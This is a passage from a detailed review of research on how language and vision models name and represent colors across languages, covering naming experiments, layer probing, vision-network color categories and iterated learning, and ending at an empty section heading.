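In the experiment reported in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, 103 people in Britain and 51 native Russian speakers named the WCS colors by choosing from a list of 15 words in their own language. Three OpenAI models chose from the same lists, ten times per color, but got a hex code instead of a colored square. The lists came from GPT-4, which the researchers had asked to name 15 basic colors in each language. The ARI between each model's map and the map of people answering in the same language was:

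| Model | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

A map made by English speakers might score about as well in Russian as GPT-4, which scored 0.54. Niedermann and colleagues compared the maps of Russian and English speakers directly and found an ARI of 0.55. The two studies used different tasks, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but GPT-4's overall score gives little reason to think it had learned anything specific to Russian.

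The Russian terms for blue are better evidence. GPT-4 most often chose "siniy" (dark blue) for 18 chips and "goluboy" (light blue) for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for people. It also separated violet from lilac, with chip counts again close to the human ones. Relabeling an English map with a single category for blue could not produce these distinctions. GPT-3.5 also separated light from dark blue, so a model can learn the distinction without training on images.

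The list made the task easier because it offered GPT-4 both Russian words for blue. GPT-4 also seems to have extended "goluboy" further into the darker blues than people did. The two words together covered about as many chips in GPT-4's map (51) as in the human one (55), but "goluboy" made up 65% of those chips for GPT-4 and 47% for people. Chip counts alone are not enough to confirm where the boundary between the two words was.

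### Twenty-two languages

Niedermann and colleagues recruited 2,280 people online and collected 121,108 names for the 330 chips in 22 languages. Participants had to pass a vocabulary test and to have been born in the country concerned and raised with only its language. The researchers excluded people who failed a color blindness test.

For most languages, maps made from two halves of the sample matched with an ARI between 0.61 and 0.80. Korean (0.42), Japanese (0.43) and Norwegian (0.56) were less reliable. The researchers also recruited English, Italian and Greek speakers on two different platforms, which makes it possible to judge how large the differences between languages are:

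| Maps compared | ARI |
|---|---|
| English speakers on two platforms | 0.70 |
| Greek speakers on two platforms | 0.63 |
| Italian speakers on two platforms | 0.61 |
| Dutch and English | 0.70 |
| Italian and English | 0.59 |
| Russian and English | 0.55 |
| Japanese and English | 0.42 |

Dutch and English speakers matched each other as well as two samples of English speakers did. Italian and English speakers matched almost as well as two samples of Italians, even though Italians divided the blues into "blu", "azzurro" and "celeste". An extra boundary or two in one part of the grid evidently changes the score for the whole grid very little, at least with samples this noisy. The Japanese map looks the most different from the English one, but two samples of Japanese speakers barely matched each other, so some of that difference is probably noise.

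The maps of any two online groups had an average ARI of 0.64, compared with 0.43 for any two WCS languages. A model that used the same map in every language and changed only the labels could therefore do fairly well in many of these 22 languages, so they are a lenient test of whether a model's boundaries change with the language.

GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, got the same instructions as the participants, professionally translated into each language. Niedermann and colleagues compared vocabulary sizes using the exponential of the entropy of the color names, $e^{H}$. This measure equals 8 if eight names are equally common, and rare names add little. The online groups averaged 8.5, compared with 5.7 in the WCS. Both models used significantly more terms than people did.

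GPT-4 tended to use more color terms in languages whose speakers also used more, but the correlation was weak (0.39) and, with only 25 groups of speakers, borderline statistically significant. People and GPT-4 shared about 59% of their color words. GPT-4's other words were often rare, such as "burgundy" and "maroon" in English.

In Vietnamese, "xanh" covers both green and blue. It was the most common name for 148 chips among Vietnamese speakers and for 140 in GPT-4's answers. So when GPT-4 answered in Vietnamese, the boundary between green and blue largely disappeared, as it did for Vietnamese speakers. If GPT-4 had kept its English categories and only changed the labels, the boundary would have remained.

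However, Vietnamese speakers can distinguish green from blue with longer phrases, such as "xanh lá cây" (leaf green) and "xanh da trời" (sky blue). The instructions asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded answers containing spaces. GPT-4 could therefore have had a separate category for green and shortened its name to "xanh". The Vietnamese participants could have done the same, so although their answers did match GPT-4's, the match may only reflect how both shorten color names.

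GPT-4's German map was much less like that of German speakers. People used "grün" (green) for 87 chips and "blau" (blue) for 71, with no separate category between them. GPT-4 used "grün" for 38 and "blau" for 42, and its largest category was "türkis" (turquoise), with 55. It also had a category for turquoise or teal in Arabic (27 chips) and Korean (24), where the human maps had none. In the earlier English test, GPT-4 chose "turquoise" for 46 chips and people chose it for only 15.

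GPT-4 uses a large turquoise category when naming colors in several languages, whether or not speakers of those languages have one. This category seems to be part of a single set of color boundaries that GPT-4 applies across languages.

Niedermann and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has language-specific color representations. Its answers clearly changed with the language, but the researchers report neither the ARI between GPT-4's map and the human map in each language nor a comparison with GPT-4's English map. Without these, the study can't show how closely the changes follow the speakers' boundaries. Both this study and the English–Russian one tested GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and current models may behave differently.

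### A shared vocabulary that shrinks

Gomez-Villa and colleagues repeated their free-naming test of 957 colors in nine languages besides English, using translated prompts and the same six vision-language models. For each language, they counted the color names that every model used:

| Language | Names shared by all models |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
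| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

They attribute the gap to training data that favors English and Chinese. That is a reasonable guess, especially since five of the six models come from Chinese developers, but the count is a poor way to test it. If $V_k$ is the set of names that model $k$ uses, the number of shared names can't exceed the size of the smallest set:

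$$|V_1 \cap V_2 \cap \dots \cap V_6| \le \min_k |V_k|$$

If five models each use 20 French color names and the sixth uses only 6, the shared vocabulary has at most 6 names. Gomez-Villa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that the shared vocabulary shrinks when they include models weaker in the language.

The lists suggest that the problem is serious. The six shared French names are "bleu", "gris", "marron", "rose", "rouge" and "violet". "Vert" (green) is missing, although by another of the researchers' counts green was the color the models mentioned most often in French. The German list has "magenta" but not "grün". A model that can answer in German has very probably learned the word for green, so at least one model may have answered in the wrong language or always added a modifier, as in "light green".

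The experiment also counted how often the models mentioned each color. The figure for green ranges from 31% in Russian to 63% in Italian, even though the colors shown were the same. It is unclear what such differences mean, because the top five percentages for French add up to 209% and so cannot be shares of answers that each name one color. The experiment also didn't compare the models' answers with those of speakers of each language. It gives some reason to suspect that smaller models name colors less reliably outside English and Chinese, but little evidence of where their boundaries fall.

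### From 47 names to seven

A stronger test needs languages that differ more. Mylonas and colleagues collected freely chosen color names from 598 speakers of American English, 600 of British English, 527 of Greek and 153 of French, and from 55 Himba speakers in Namibia. They used 600 color samples, including many pale and dull ones that the WCS grid leaves out. The Himba speakers viewed the samples on calibrated tablets inside tents and named all 600 samples aloud. The others took part online, on their own screens.

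The researchers trained a model for each language to predict how likely speakers are to use each name for any given color. Each model combines hundreds of decision trees, which divide color space with straight cuts. Some of the trees work on a rotated copy of the space, so they can make slanted cuts in the original. Slanted cuts help with boundaries that depend on both hue and lightness, such as the one between the Greek blues "galazio" (light) and "ble" (dark).

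They then predicted the most likely name at each of 7,072 evenly spaced points and kept every name that was the most likely at four or more of them. They call these names indispensable. American English had 47, British English and Greek had 32 each, French had 27 and Himba had 7.

The number of color names depends a good deal on the type of model. With another type of tree ensemble, American English had 32 names and British English 34, so the apparent gap between the two may not be real. The contrast with Himba is much more reliable, since Himba had six or seven names with every type of model the researchers tried. One Himba name, "burou", corresponds to nine American English names, including "sky blue", "navy blue", "teal" and "turquoise". Another, "serandu", covers both red and pink.

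The Himba list also includes "grine", for greenish colors. Earlier fieldwork recorded only five basic terms, with "burou" covering both green and blue, so a model that learned Himba color names from the older literature could be out of date.

### Claude Sonnet 4's words and colors

Mylonas and colleagues used these data to test Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. For each pair of languages, they opened a new chat in which they asked Claude to translate the indispensable names and then to give the best RGB example of each translated word. Claude made 552 translations, from each of the four written languages into the other three and into Himba.

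A translation of a color name counted as correct if it was the word that speakers of the other language used for the most similar set of colors. Bilingual speakers mostly approved of a sample of these translations, rating them 0.80 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the rated translations involved Himba.

The researchers scored Claude's words from 0 to 100 by how many sequences of letters and words they shared with the correct translation. They scored its colors by their distance from the focal color of the target word. This distance is again written $\Delta E$, but it is measured in a newer color space than CIELAB, in which 1 is roughly the smallest difference people can see.

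| Language translated into | Word score | Color error ($\Delta E$) |
|---|---|---|
| American English | 73.2 | 16.9 |
| British English | 67.2 | 19.3 |
| French | 54.6 | 16.9 |
| Greek | 54.3 | 18.6 |
| Himba | 28.9 | 28.1 |

The word scoring is stricter than it appears because it penalizes synonyms. For example, "lavender" scored only 7 when the correct answer was "lilac". Even so, Himba's low score is unsurprising because the language has very little written text.

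Claude's RGB values for color words barely changed with the language. For example, it gave pure blue, (0, 0, 255), for English "blue", French "bleu" and Greek "ble". Mylonas and colleagues conclude that Claude applies the same Western-centered color prototypes in every language and doesn't ground color words in how each language's speakers use them.

### How much of the error is cultural

The evidence that Claude gave nearly the same colors in every language is solid for the prompts used. Its color errors are weaker evidence of a cultural failure, because it already had an error of 16.9 in American English. If the errors reflected distance from an American prototype, they should have been smaller in British English than in Greek or French, since the centers of the basic categories in American and British English were only 1.6 units apart on average. Instead, they were larger in British English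 than in either language.

Human data sets also differ on focal colors. The American English focal colors in the new study were on average 12.1 units from those in an earlier English color dictionary, built by other researchers from a large online survey. For the eleven basic terms, the average was 8.9. Part of this gap comes from the methods used, such as showing colors on a gray rather than a white background. So a fair baseline for Claude's 16.9 in American English is probably closer to 12 than to 0.

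Some of the remaining error may come from asking for RGB values. Web pages in every language use the code (0, 0, 255) for blue, and a model trained on many of them may give that code by default. People in the study saw samples based on Munsell colors, which do not include such an intense blue. Asking Claude to choose the best blue from the same 600 samples would be a fairer comparison.

To estimate how much of the Himba error is specific to Himba, suppose that Claude gives the same color for a word and its Himba translation. Let $a$ be the average distance from Claude's colors to the American English focal colors, and $b$ the average distance from those to the Himba focal colors. The average error for Himba can't be more than $a + b$, so

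$$b \ge 28.1 - 16.9 \approx 11$$

The true value could be larger, because errors in a three-dimensional space do not simply add. If the two shifts were at right angles, $b$ would be about 22.5. The difference between the languages could therefore be substantial, but the data don't show how much of the 28.1 is due to it.

Not everything in $b$ is necessarily cultural, either. If Claude correctly translates both "sky blue" and "navy blue" as "burou" but still gives the original English colors, at least one of them must be far from the Himba focal color. Something like this may have happened. When the researchers asked about Himba words directly, Claude said it did not know enough to give RGB values, but it gave them after translating from another language. It may have reused the color of the word it had just translated.

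The Himba focal colors are also not quite what Claude was asked for. Mylonas and colleagues did not ask people to pick the best example of each name. They used the color with the highest probability given the name,

$$f_w = \arg\max_c P(c|w)$$

and averaged the colors if several tied. Himba speakers agree strongly on their few broad categories, so ties could be common, and the average of a broad category need not be what a speaker would call its best example.

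All of this concerns focal colors, which do not determine where the boundaries fall. The human data could also be used to test boundaries, since they include predicted names throughout color space. The researchers say that preliminary tests of other models gave similar results, but the published scores cover only Claude Sonnet 4.

### How maps can change while focal colors stay fixed

GPT-4's maps changed with the language, while Claude's focal colors hardly did. The models may differ, but the researchers also tested them differently. GPT-4 received a color with translated instructions and had to name it. Claude received a list of words, translated them, and then immediately had to produce colors for them. The reported prompts for Claude were in English, so its task may have encouraged it to treat words from different languages as labels for the same colors.

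But both results could be true of a single model. For example, a model could be shown eight chips, numbered 1 to 8 from pale blue to navy. Its best example of both English "blue" and Greek "ble" is chip 7, and its best example of Greek "galazio" is chip 2. It gives each chip the available name whose best example is nearest. If "blue" is the only name available in English, it covers all eight chips. In Greek, "galazio" covers chips 1 to 4 and "ble" covers chips 5 to 8. The ARI between the two maps is 0, even though "blue" and "ble" have the same focal color.

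Broad categories such as Vietnamese "xanh" need a slightly different explanation, because one focal color can't represent both green and blue well. The model might have a single detailed map, $g$, with categories such as light blue, dark blue and green, and translate each of them into whatever word the language provides:

$$w_L(c) = T_L\big(g(c)\big)$$

where $T_L$ is the translation into language $L$. Vietnamese merges the model's green and blue, while Russian keeps its light and dark blue apart. This would be neither a relabeled English map nor a separate map for each language. It would also explain why GPT-4 used so much turquoise in German, Arabic and Korean.

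*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* raises a similar possibility, that GPT-4 has one underlying representation of color and maps it to names differently in each language. Alternatively, the language may change the representation itself. Naming alone can't show which is true, but Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found that models arrange color descriptions most similarly across languages in their early layers and less similarly in later ones.

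People may partly work this way too. English speakers asked to sort blues into light and dark put the boundary almost exactly where Russian speakers did. But a single detailed map can account for all human languages only if it contains all their boundaries, and Berinmo has boundaries that do not correspond to those of English.

Researchers can test the shared-map explanation by comparing two languages that both have basic words for green and blue but whose speakers divide them at different chips. If a model only merges or separates the categories of one detailed map, every boundary it draws in any language must already be on that map, so it should tend to use the same dividing line in both languages. If it has a separate map for each language, it should divide the colors where that language's speakers do. The test requires prompts written in each language, a choice between just those two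 words, and closely spaced colors around the boundary. The model must also be proficient in both languages, which rules out Berinmo and, judging by Claude's answers, probably Himba.

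## How color is arranged inside language and vision models

A neural network processes its input in layers and chooses a color name in the last step. Researchers can record the activations at each layer to see how a model arranges colors before it picks a word. If a model used one detailed color map for every language, that map would have to be somewhere in these layers. However, the arrangement does not fully determine the names, because the last step can move a boundary between two names even if the arrangement stays the same.

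To see why, suppose that the last step gives each word $w$ a score for the color $c$:

$$s_w(c) = a_w \cdot h(c) + b_w$$

Here $h(c)$ is the model's internal list of numbers for the color, and $a_w$ and $b_w$ are numbers the model has learned for the word. The model picks the word with the highest score, so the boundary between green and blue falls where those two words have equal scores. On the eight-chip strip from green to blue, suppose $h(c)$ is the chip's number and the green score minus the blue score is $4.5 - h(c)$. The boundary then falls between chips 4 and 5. Changing 4.5 to 5.5 moves the boundary by one chip but doesn't change any of the distances between the colors.

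A model can also name the chips correctly without arranging them correctly. If it has a separate feature for each of the eight chips, they are all equally far apart, so chip 4 is no closer to chip 5 than to chip 8. The last step can still attach the right name to each chip.

### Color structure learned from text

Much of this research began with text-only models. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared these models' vectors for American English color names with the CIELAB coordinates of the color chips that people gave those names. They used representational similarity analysis and a linear map that predicts a chip's coordinates from the vector for its name. Both methods showed a significant match, closer on average for warm colors than for cool ones. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector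 based on the words around it, also did well, so much of the structure may come from simple patterns of word co-occurrence.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether language models could connect color words to RGB numbers from examples in a prompt. Each prompt paired RGB numbers with names for six primary and secondary colors and 57 colors from one region of color space, such as the reds. The model then had to name a color from another region, such as a blue. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 23% right, and the largest GPT-2 model got 10%.

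To rule out the possibility that GPT-3 had memorized tables of color codes, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole color space, which gave every color name a new code but kept the relations between colors the same. GPT-3 still got 21% right, compared with 11% when they assigned names to codes at random. They conclude that GPT-3 may have used color relations it had learned from text.

But a simpler rule could produce the same pattern. The prompt always included plain colors such as red and blue, and the scoring accepted "red" as an answer for "deep tuscan red". A model could find the example with the closest numbers and copy its name. This would work in the original and rotated spaces but not in the random one. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough for this task.

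Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected almost a million English color names invented by internet users and tested three text models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The models' arrangement of the names generally matched color space poorly, and the match worsened as the names became more subjective. People might not do much better, since nobody could work out the exact color of "mysterious skyscape" from its name, but the study didn't measure human performance on this task.

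The same models did surprisingly well at comparing colors. Given two names, such as "rotten meat red" and "ripe red pepper", they often ranked the right comparison (here "darker") first among 81 possibilities. So a model may capture how two descriptions relate even when its vectors do not line up well with color space. But some of this success could come from guessing common comparisons. A baseline that always ranks "darker" and "lighter" first would show how much.

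Researchers can also ask a model directly how similar two colors are. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* tested GPT models on 14 colors of the spectrum, written as hex codes. The models rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, ten times, after seeing three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with human ones at 0.89, and the older models' at more than 0.6. The researchers also used GPT-4's ratings of a larger set of 23 colors to place them on a plane, with similar colors close together, and the colors formed the color wheel.

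GPT-4's advantage over its predecessors was about as large for musical pitch as for color, so its training on images as well as text probably does not explain it.

However, a high correlation can hide differences in detail. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) describes a stricter test with 93 colors, in which an algorithm had to match the colors in two unlabeled tables using only the pattern of similarities. It found correspondences between people and language models. It could not match the judgments of people with typical color vision to distances in RGB or CIELAB, even though the correlations were reasonably high. CIELAB is therefore an imperfect standard for a model's internal color space, and a model could differ from it partly because people do too.

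The wheel also appears in models' word vectors, without any ratings. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, 2025) took the vectors for color words from an OpenAI text-embedding model and reduced them from 3,072 dimensions to three. The words lay roughly on a loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow and orange.

### Six language models, layer by layer

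Loyola and colleagues (2026) looked at where in a model this structure appears. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and PaliGemma 2, which also accepts images. They gave the models written color descriptions rather than colors. One collection had 8,521 mostly plain descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and another had 21,364 more fanciful ones in six languages.

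For each description, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens at every layer. At each layer, they calculated how similar each pair of descriptions was, then used a version of centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare these similarities with those of the actual colors in CIELAB. They then compared languages in the same way, using descriptions of the same colors.

The match with CIELAB ranged from about 0.0 to 0.2, and the match between languages from about 0.15 to 0.7. Both were usually highest in the early layers. On the English descriptions, the match with CIELAB peaked between layers 0 and 6 and fell by about 80% by the final layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a color structure that is partly shared across languages but only weakly connected to perception.

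However, the match peaked at layer 0 for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and layer 0 is only the table of word vectors, before the network has computed anything. The average vectors for "dark red" and "bright red" are half identical at that layer because both contain "red", and the two colors are also similar. Even a model with random word vectors would therefore match CIELAB to some extent, because people reuse words for similar colors. These shared words may be why descriptions containing a basic color term had peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, while the others peaked at 0.07 to 0.10.

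The same reasoning applies to the match between languages. If English speakers use "green" for two colors and Russian speakers use "zelyonyy" for both, the two colors will have similar descriptions in each language, whatever the model has learned. Loyola and colleagues checked that shuffled data gave scores near zero, but shuffling separates the words from their colors. A better control would give every word a random vector and leave the descriptions intact. Without that control, the high early match between languages is poor evidence that a model has one color map for all the languages.

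Averaging over tokens can also hide structure. These models process text from left to right, so the activations for "dark" are the same in "dark red" and "dark green", and half of each average contains no information about hue. At layer 0, the average is the same for "blue green" and "green blue".

Using only the last token, which follows the rest of the description, raised the peak match from 0.21 to 0.24 in Llama and from 0.19 to 0.23 in Qwen but reduced it from 0.22 to 0.04 in Mistral, so it is not a reliable fix. The low scores in the final layer therefore depend partly on how the researchers summarized each description. They also don't show what would happen if the model had to name a color, because in this experiment the final layer was predicting whatever might follow the description.

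### Weak alignment and accurate classification

Loyola and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input. For Mistral, a probe at layer 6 distinguished warm from cool colors with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe can be this accurate even though the CIELAB match is at most 0.2, because a probe needs only one useful direction in the activations, while CKA depends on all of them.

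Suppose a model has $d$ unrelated features that vary equally, and one of them is $+1$ for warm colors and $-1$ for cool ones. A probe can use that feature alone and classify every color correctly. But if we compare all the features with the warm/cool distinction itself, linear CKA gives

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With 100 features, the score is 0.1. The other 99 may help with grammar or with other meanings of "orange", and they lower the score without making the colors harder to classify.

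So accurate classification does not require a close match with CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues nevertheless argue that alignment and accuracy are correlated, and say that the two peak at the same layer in Mistral. But their tables put Mistral's peak alignment at layer 0, not layer 6. There may be a relationship, but it is not a strong one. Of the 120 correlations they calculated between measures of alignment and accuracy, 12.5% were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

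The 96.7% is also weak evidence about boundaries, because the probe only had to separate two very broad groups of colors from their descriptions. It could have done so largely by learning that "red" is warm and "blue" is cool.

A probe shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models that accept images in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They found a direction for each of six colors by averaging the activations for images containing that color and subtracting the overall average. They then took the activations for a photograph of a red rose, removed the red component and added the same amount of blue. Qwen 2.5 VL described the rose as blue.

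These directions affect what the model answers. Because the experiment replaced one typical color with another, it did not measure where the name changes. Researchers could find that point by moving gradually from green to blue and recording when the model switches words.

### Can text alone teach color?

These experiments bear on an older argument about whether a person or machine can learn meaning from words alone. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews both sides. Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only through other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which text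 contains.

Xie and Alanwar think a model can learn from text which concepts are similar and how they combine, but not the content that the senses supply. They compare such a model to a person born blind. Blind and sighted people agree in most respects about how animals look, and they differ most on color.

Text-only models learn which color words are similar and can recover the order of the hues, which supports an optimistic view of how well they learn color structure. None of these experiments addresses whether anything in such a model resembles the experience of red.

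Color boundaries are harder to learn from relations between words. A text might place teal between green and blue without indicating which color chip is the last green one. A model could still learn boundaries from color codes paired with names in its training text, but those names came from people who had looked at the colors, so its success would not show that relations between words are enough.

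### Finding a border inside a vision network

Vision networks can be used to test whether color categories can form without words. de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, studied ResNet-18, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The network had no color names, so they needed another way to find the borders between its color categories.

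The researchers replaced the network's last layer with a new classifier and kept the rest fixed. They trained the classifier on a few narrow bands of hue, then tested it on the whole hue circle to see which band it assigned each color to. Then they shifted the bands slightly and repeated the training and testing.

On the eight-chip strip, for example, if the network represents the colors evenly and the bands are at chips 2 and 6, the border should fall halfway between them, at chip 4. Moving the bands to chips 3 and 7 should move the border to chip 5. If the border stays at chip 4, the network's activations probably change more abruptly there than elsewhere.

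Most of the borders stayed roughly in place. De Vries and colleagues combined the results for four to nine bands and found about seven borders on the hue circle. They confirmed most of them with a search that started from random sets of borders and kept those whose categories the network learned fastest. The two methods differed most clearly on the border between green and turquoise, which is also where people vary most.

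Ten people then did a similar task, matching each color to one of seven colored disks. Their category borders largely agreed with the network's. In both cases, green covered the widest range of hues, and the categories between red and yellow were narrower.

When the researchers trained the same kind of network on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes, its borders were much less like human ones, so the task must matter. The borders therefore cannot come only from the hue circle, which follows the edges of the RGB color space and is not evenly spaced to the eye. The colors in the photographs may matter too, since grouping them by similarity partly reproduced the borders.

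The network's training also involved some human categories. In an evaluation published with *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, the journal's editor notes that people had labeled the training images. The labels named objects rather than colors, but they still reflected distinctions that people find worth naming.

### What object recognition explains

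In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) tested 28 networks with a different method. He trained a simple classifier on each network's activations to pick the odd one out of four images that differed only in color. He then gave it two images in a test color and one in each of two focal colors, such as the best green and the best blue. If the classifier picked the blue image as the odd one out, the test color counted as closer to green. He repeated this for every pair of eight focal colors to assign each test color a category.

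Networks trained to recognize objects matched the human category for up to 76% of the 209 chips. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, reached 89% with its vision component alone and 95% when choosing among color words. Akbarinia concludes that vision explains most of the human categories and language explains much of the rest.

One of the two object-recognition networks was right for 68% of chips, but this is less impressive given that a baseline scored the same by giving each chip the name of the nearest focal color in RGB. The baseline did much worse when Akbarinia counted only confident answers, so the network was not just applying the same rule. But the focal colors came from people, and they already determine much of where the boundaries fall. CLIP also trained on far more images than the object-recognition networks, so its advantage may not come from language.

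Akbarinia's comparison of training tasks is more convincing, because 24 of the networks had the same design and the same training images. Their best scores ranged from 16% to 82%. Networks that classified objects or scenes did well, while those trained on low-level tasks, such as finding edges in a flat image, scored close to chance. Training on scene classification can therefore produce humanlike color categories, as training on object recognition does.

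Akbarinia also found that networks with different color categories could have similar underlying representations. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) provides further evidence that categories and representations can differ. Igali and Shamoi compared eleven vision networks with a model of how strongly people associate each color with 86 overlapping categories, based on a survey of 2,496 people. Two networks trained to fill in missing parts of images matched the human pattern of similarities best, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 for the others. But when Igali and Shamoi clustered the networks' activations, all eleven matched the human categories about equally well, with adjusted Rand indexes between 0.27 and 0.36.

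The fixed borders that de Vries and colleagues found are better evidence about boundaries than these similarity scores, but they don't show where a given language puts its boundaries. Vietnamese and Russian speakers divide the same blues and greens differently, while a single network has only one set of borders. At most, those borders are places where a language could easily put a boundary.

Researchers could use the shifting-band method to find a color-naming model's internal border between green and blue, then compare that border with the point where the model's answers switch. Suppose people switch names after chip 4 but the model switches after chip 5. If the model's internal border is also after chip 5, its color representation may need to change. If the internal border is after chip 4, the error probably arises when the model chooses a word, and more training on color names might be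 enough to correct it.

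## Whether models reinvent human-like categories when they learn new ones

A model that names colors as English speakers do may only be repeating its training data, which contains many English descriptions of colors and tables of color codes. To find out whether it would form human-like categories without that help, researchers can teach it made-up color words and see how it changes their meanings.

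A single lesson isn't very informative, because the result depends mostly on the examples in it. Iterated learning therefore uses a chain of learners. The first learner sees some colors with made-up names assigned at random, then names all the colors. A random sample of those answers becomes the lesson for the second learner, and so on. Each learner has to guess names for the colors that were not in the lesson. If learners tend to make some guesses more than others, those guesses become more common along the chain, while the influence of the random start fades.

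### When a chain reveals the learners' bias

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, $P(h)$, the probability it assigns to each possible language $h$ before hearing any data. After hearing data $d$, it calculates the updated probabilities, $P(h|d)$, and picks a language at random in proportion to them. It then uses that language to produce data for the next learner.

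If one learner's language follows the prior, the next learner's does too:

$$\sum_d P(h|d) \sum_{h'} P(d|h')\,P(h') = \sum_d P(h|d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

The inner sum is the overall probability of the data, and averaging the updated probabilities over all possible data gives back the prior. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain converges to the prior from any starting language, regardless of how much data each learner gets. After enough generations, each language appears in the chain with a frequency that matches the probability learners gave it before seeing any data.

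This no longer holds if learners always choose the most probable language. Take the eight-chip strip from green to blue, and suppose there are only two languages, one with the boundary after chip 4 and the other with it after chip 5. Learners favor the boundary after chip 4, with a prior of 70%. Each learner hears one name for chip 5, the only chip on which the languages differ, and speakers sometimes use the wrong name by mistake. In the long run, the boundary falls after chip 4 in this share of generations:

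| How learners choose a language | Speakers err 10% of the time | Speakers err 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in proportion to its probability | 70% | 70% |
| Always the more probable one | 50% | 100% |

Learners who always choose the more probable language believe what they hear if speakers rarely err, so their preference disappears from the results. If speakers err often, these learners ignore what they hear, and a mild preference becomes universal. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes a similar result by Simon Kirby and colleagues, in which cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong universals and can also hide strong biases. So a chain can show the direction of a bias without showing its strength.

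The proof also requires that every learner have the same prior and that the chain never get stuck. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* entry, what happens when learners have different biases is still an open question. A chain of copies of one language model meets the requirement of a shared prior better than a chain of people does.

Getting stuck is a danger for color words. Suppose a six-word system has one word that covers 16 of the 330 chips, and the next learner sees 36 examples. The chance that none of those examples includes that word is about 15%. A learner who has never seen the word has little reason to use it, so it will probably die out. Over many generations, a vocabulary could shrink this way even if the learners had no preference for a small one.

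### Chains of people

The main human experiment is by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*. They ran 20 chains that started from random categories. Each chain had 13 generations and used two to six made-up words. Every participant saw six examples per word, which stayed on the screen while they named all 330 WCS colors. Ten more chains started from vertical or horizontal bands of color, to check whether the starting point still mattered by the end.

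The random categories quickly became regular. Xu and colleagues compared them with the naming systems of individual WCS speakers using the variation of information,

$$\text{VI}(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) - 2\,I(A;B)$$

which uses the same quantities as NID but does not scale the result to run from 0 to 1. From the fourth generation on, the chains were about as far from the WCS languages, on average, as those languages were from each other.

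A lower VI alone could be misleading, because VI tends to fall when a system loses words and $H(A)$ gets smaller. It also falls when neighboring colors start to share a name. The rotation test controls for both effects. The rotated maps fit the WCS significantly worse, so the chains' maps reflected something about where human categories lie.

However, all the participants spoke English and may have used English categories as a guide. Xu and colleagues asked nine other people to name the same colors with six basic English terms, and found that the chains differed from these maps more than the nine maps differed from each other. This control is weak because 16 of the 20 chains had at most five words, so they could not have reproduced a six-word map. Someone with two words might use one for everything they would call red, yellow or white in English and the other for the rest. That map would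 look very unlike the English one even though all its boundaries came from English. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out the influence of English would require testing speakers of many languages.

Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, reanalyzed the same chains and found that they moved toward the IB limit. In all but two chains, the final system was more efficient than all 1,000 permuted versions of it. This was somewhat surprising, because the participants never had to communicate. If they had only favored words that were easy to learn, they should have drifted toward a single word for everything. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may have a built-in preference for informative words, but say the result could also be an artifact of the experiment's design.

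To avoid color words, Imel and colleagues also analyzed an experiment with Shepard circles, which vary in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Few people have ready-made categories for these. The 12 chains in this experiment also became more efficient. Eight ended with categories based only on angle, two with categories based only on size, and two with no distinctions. The efficiency result is less independent here than for color, because they used the same chains to estimate how much attention people pay to each feature.

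### Chains of language models

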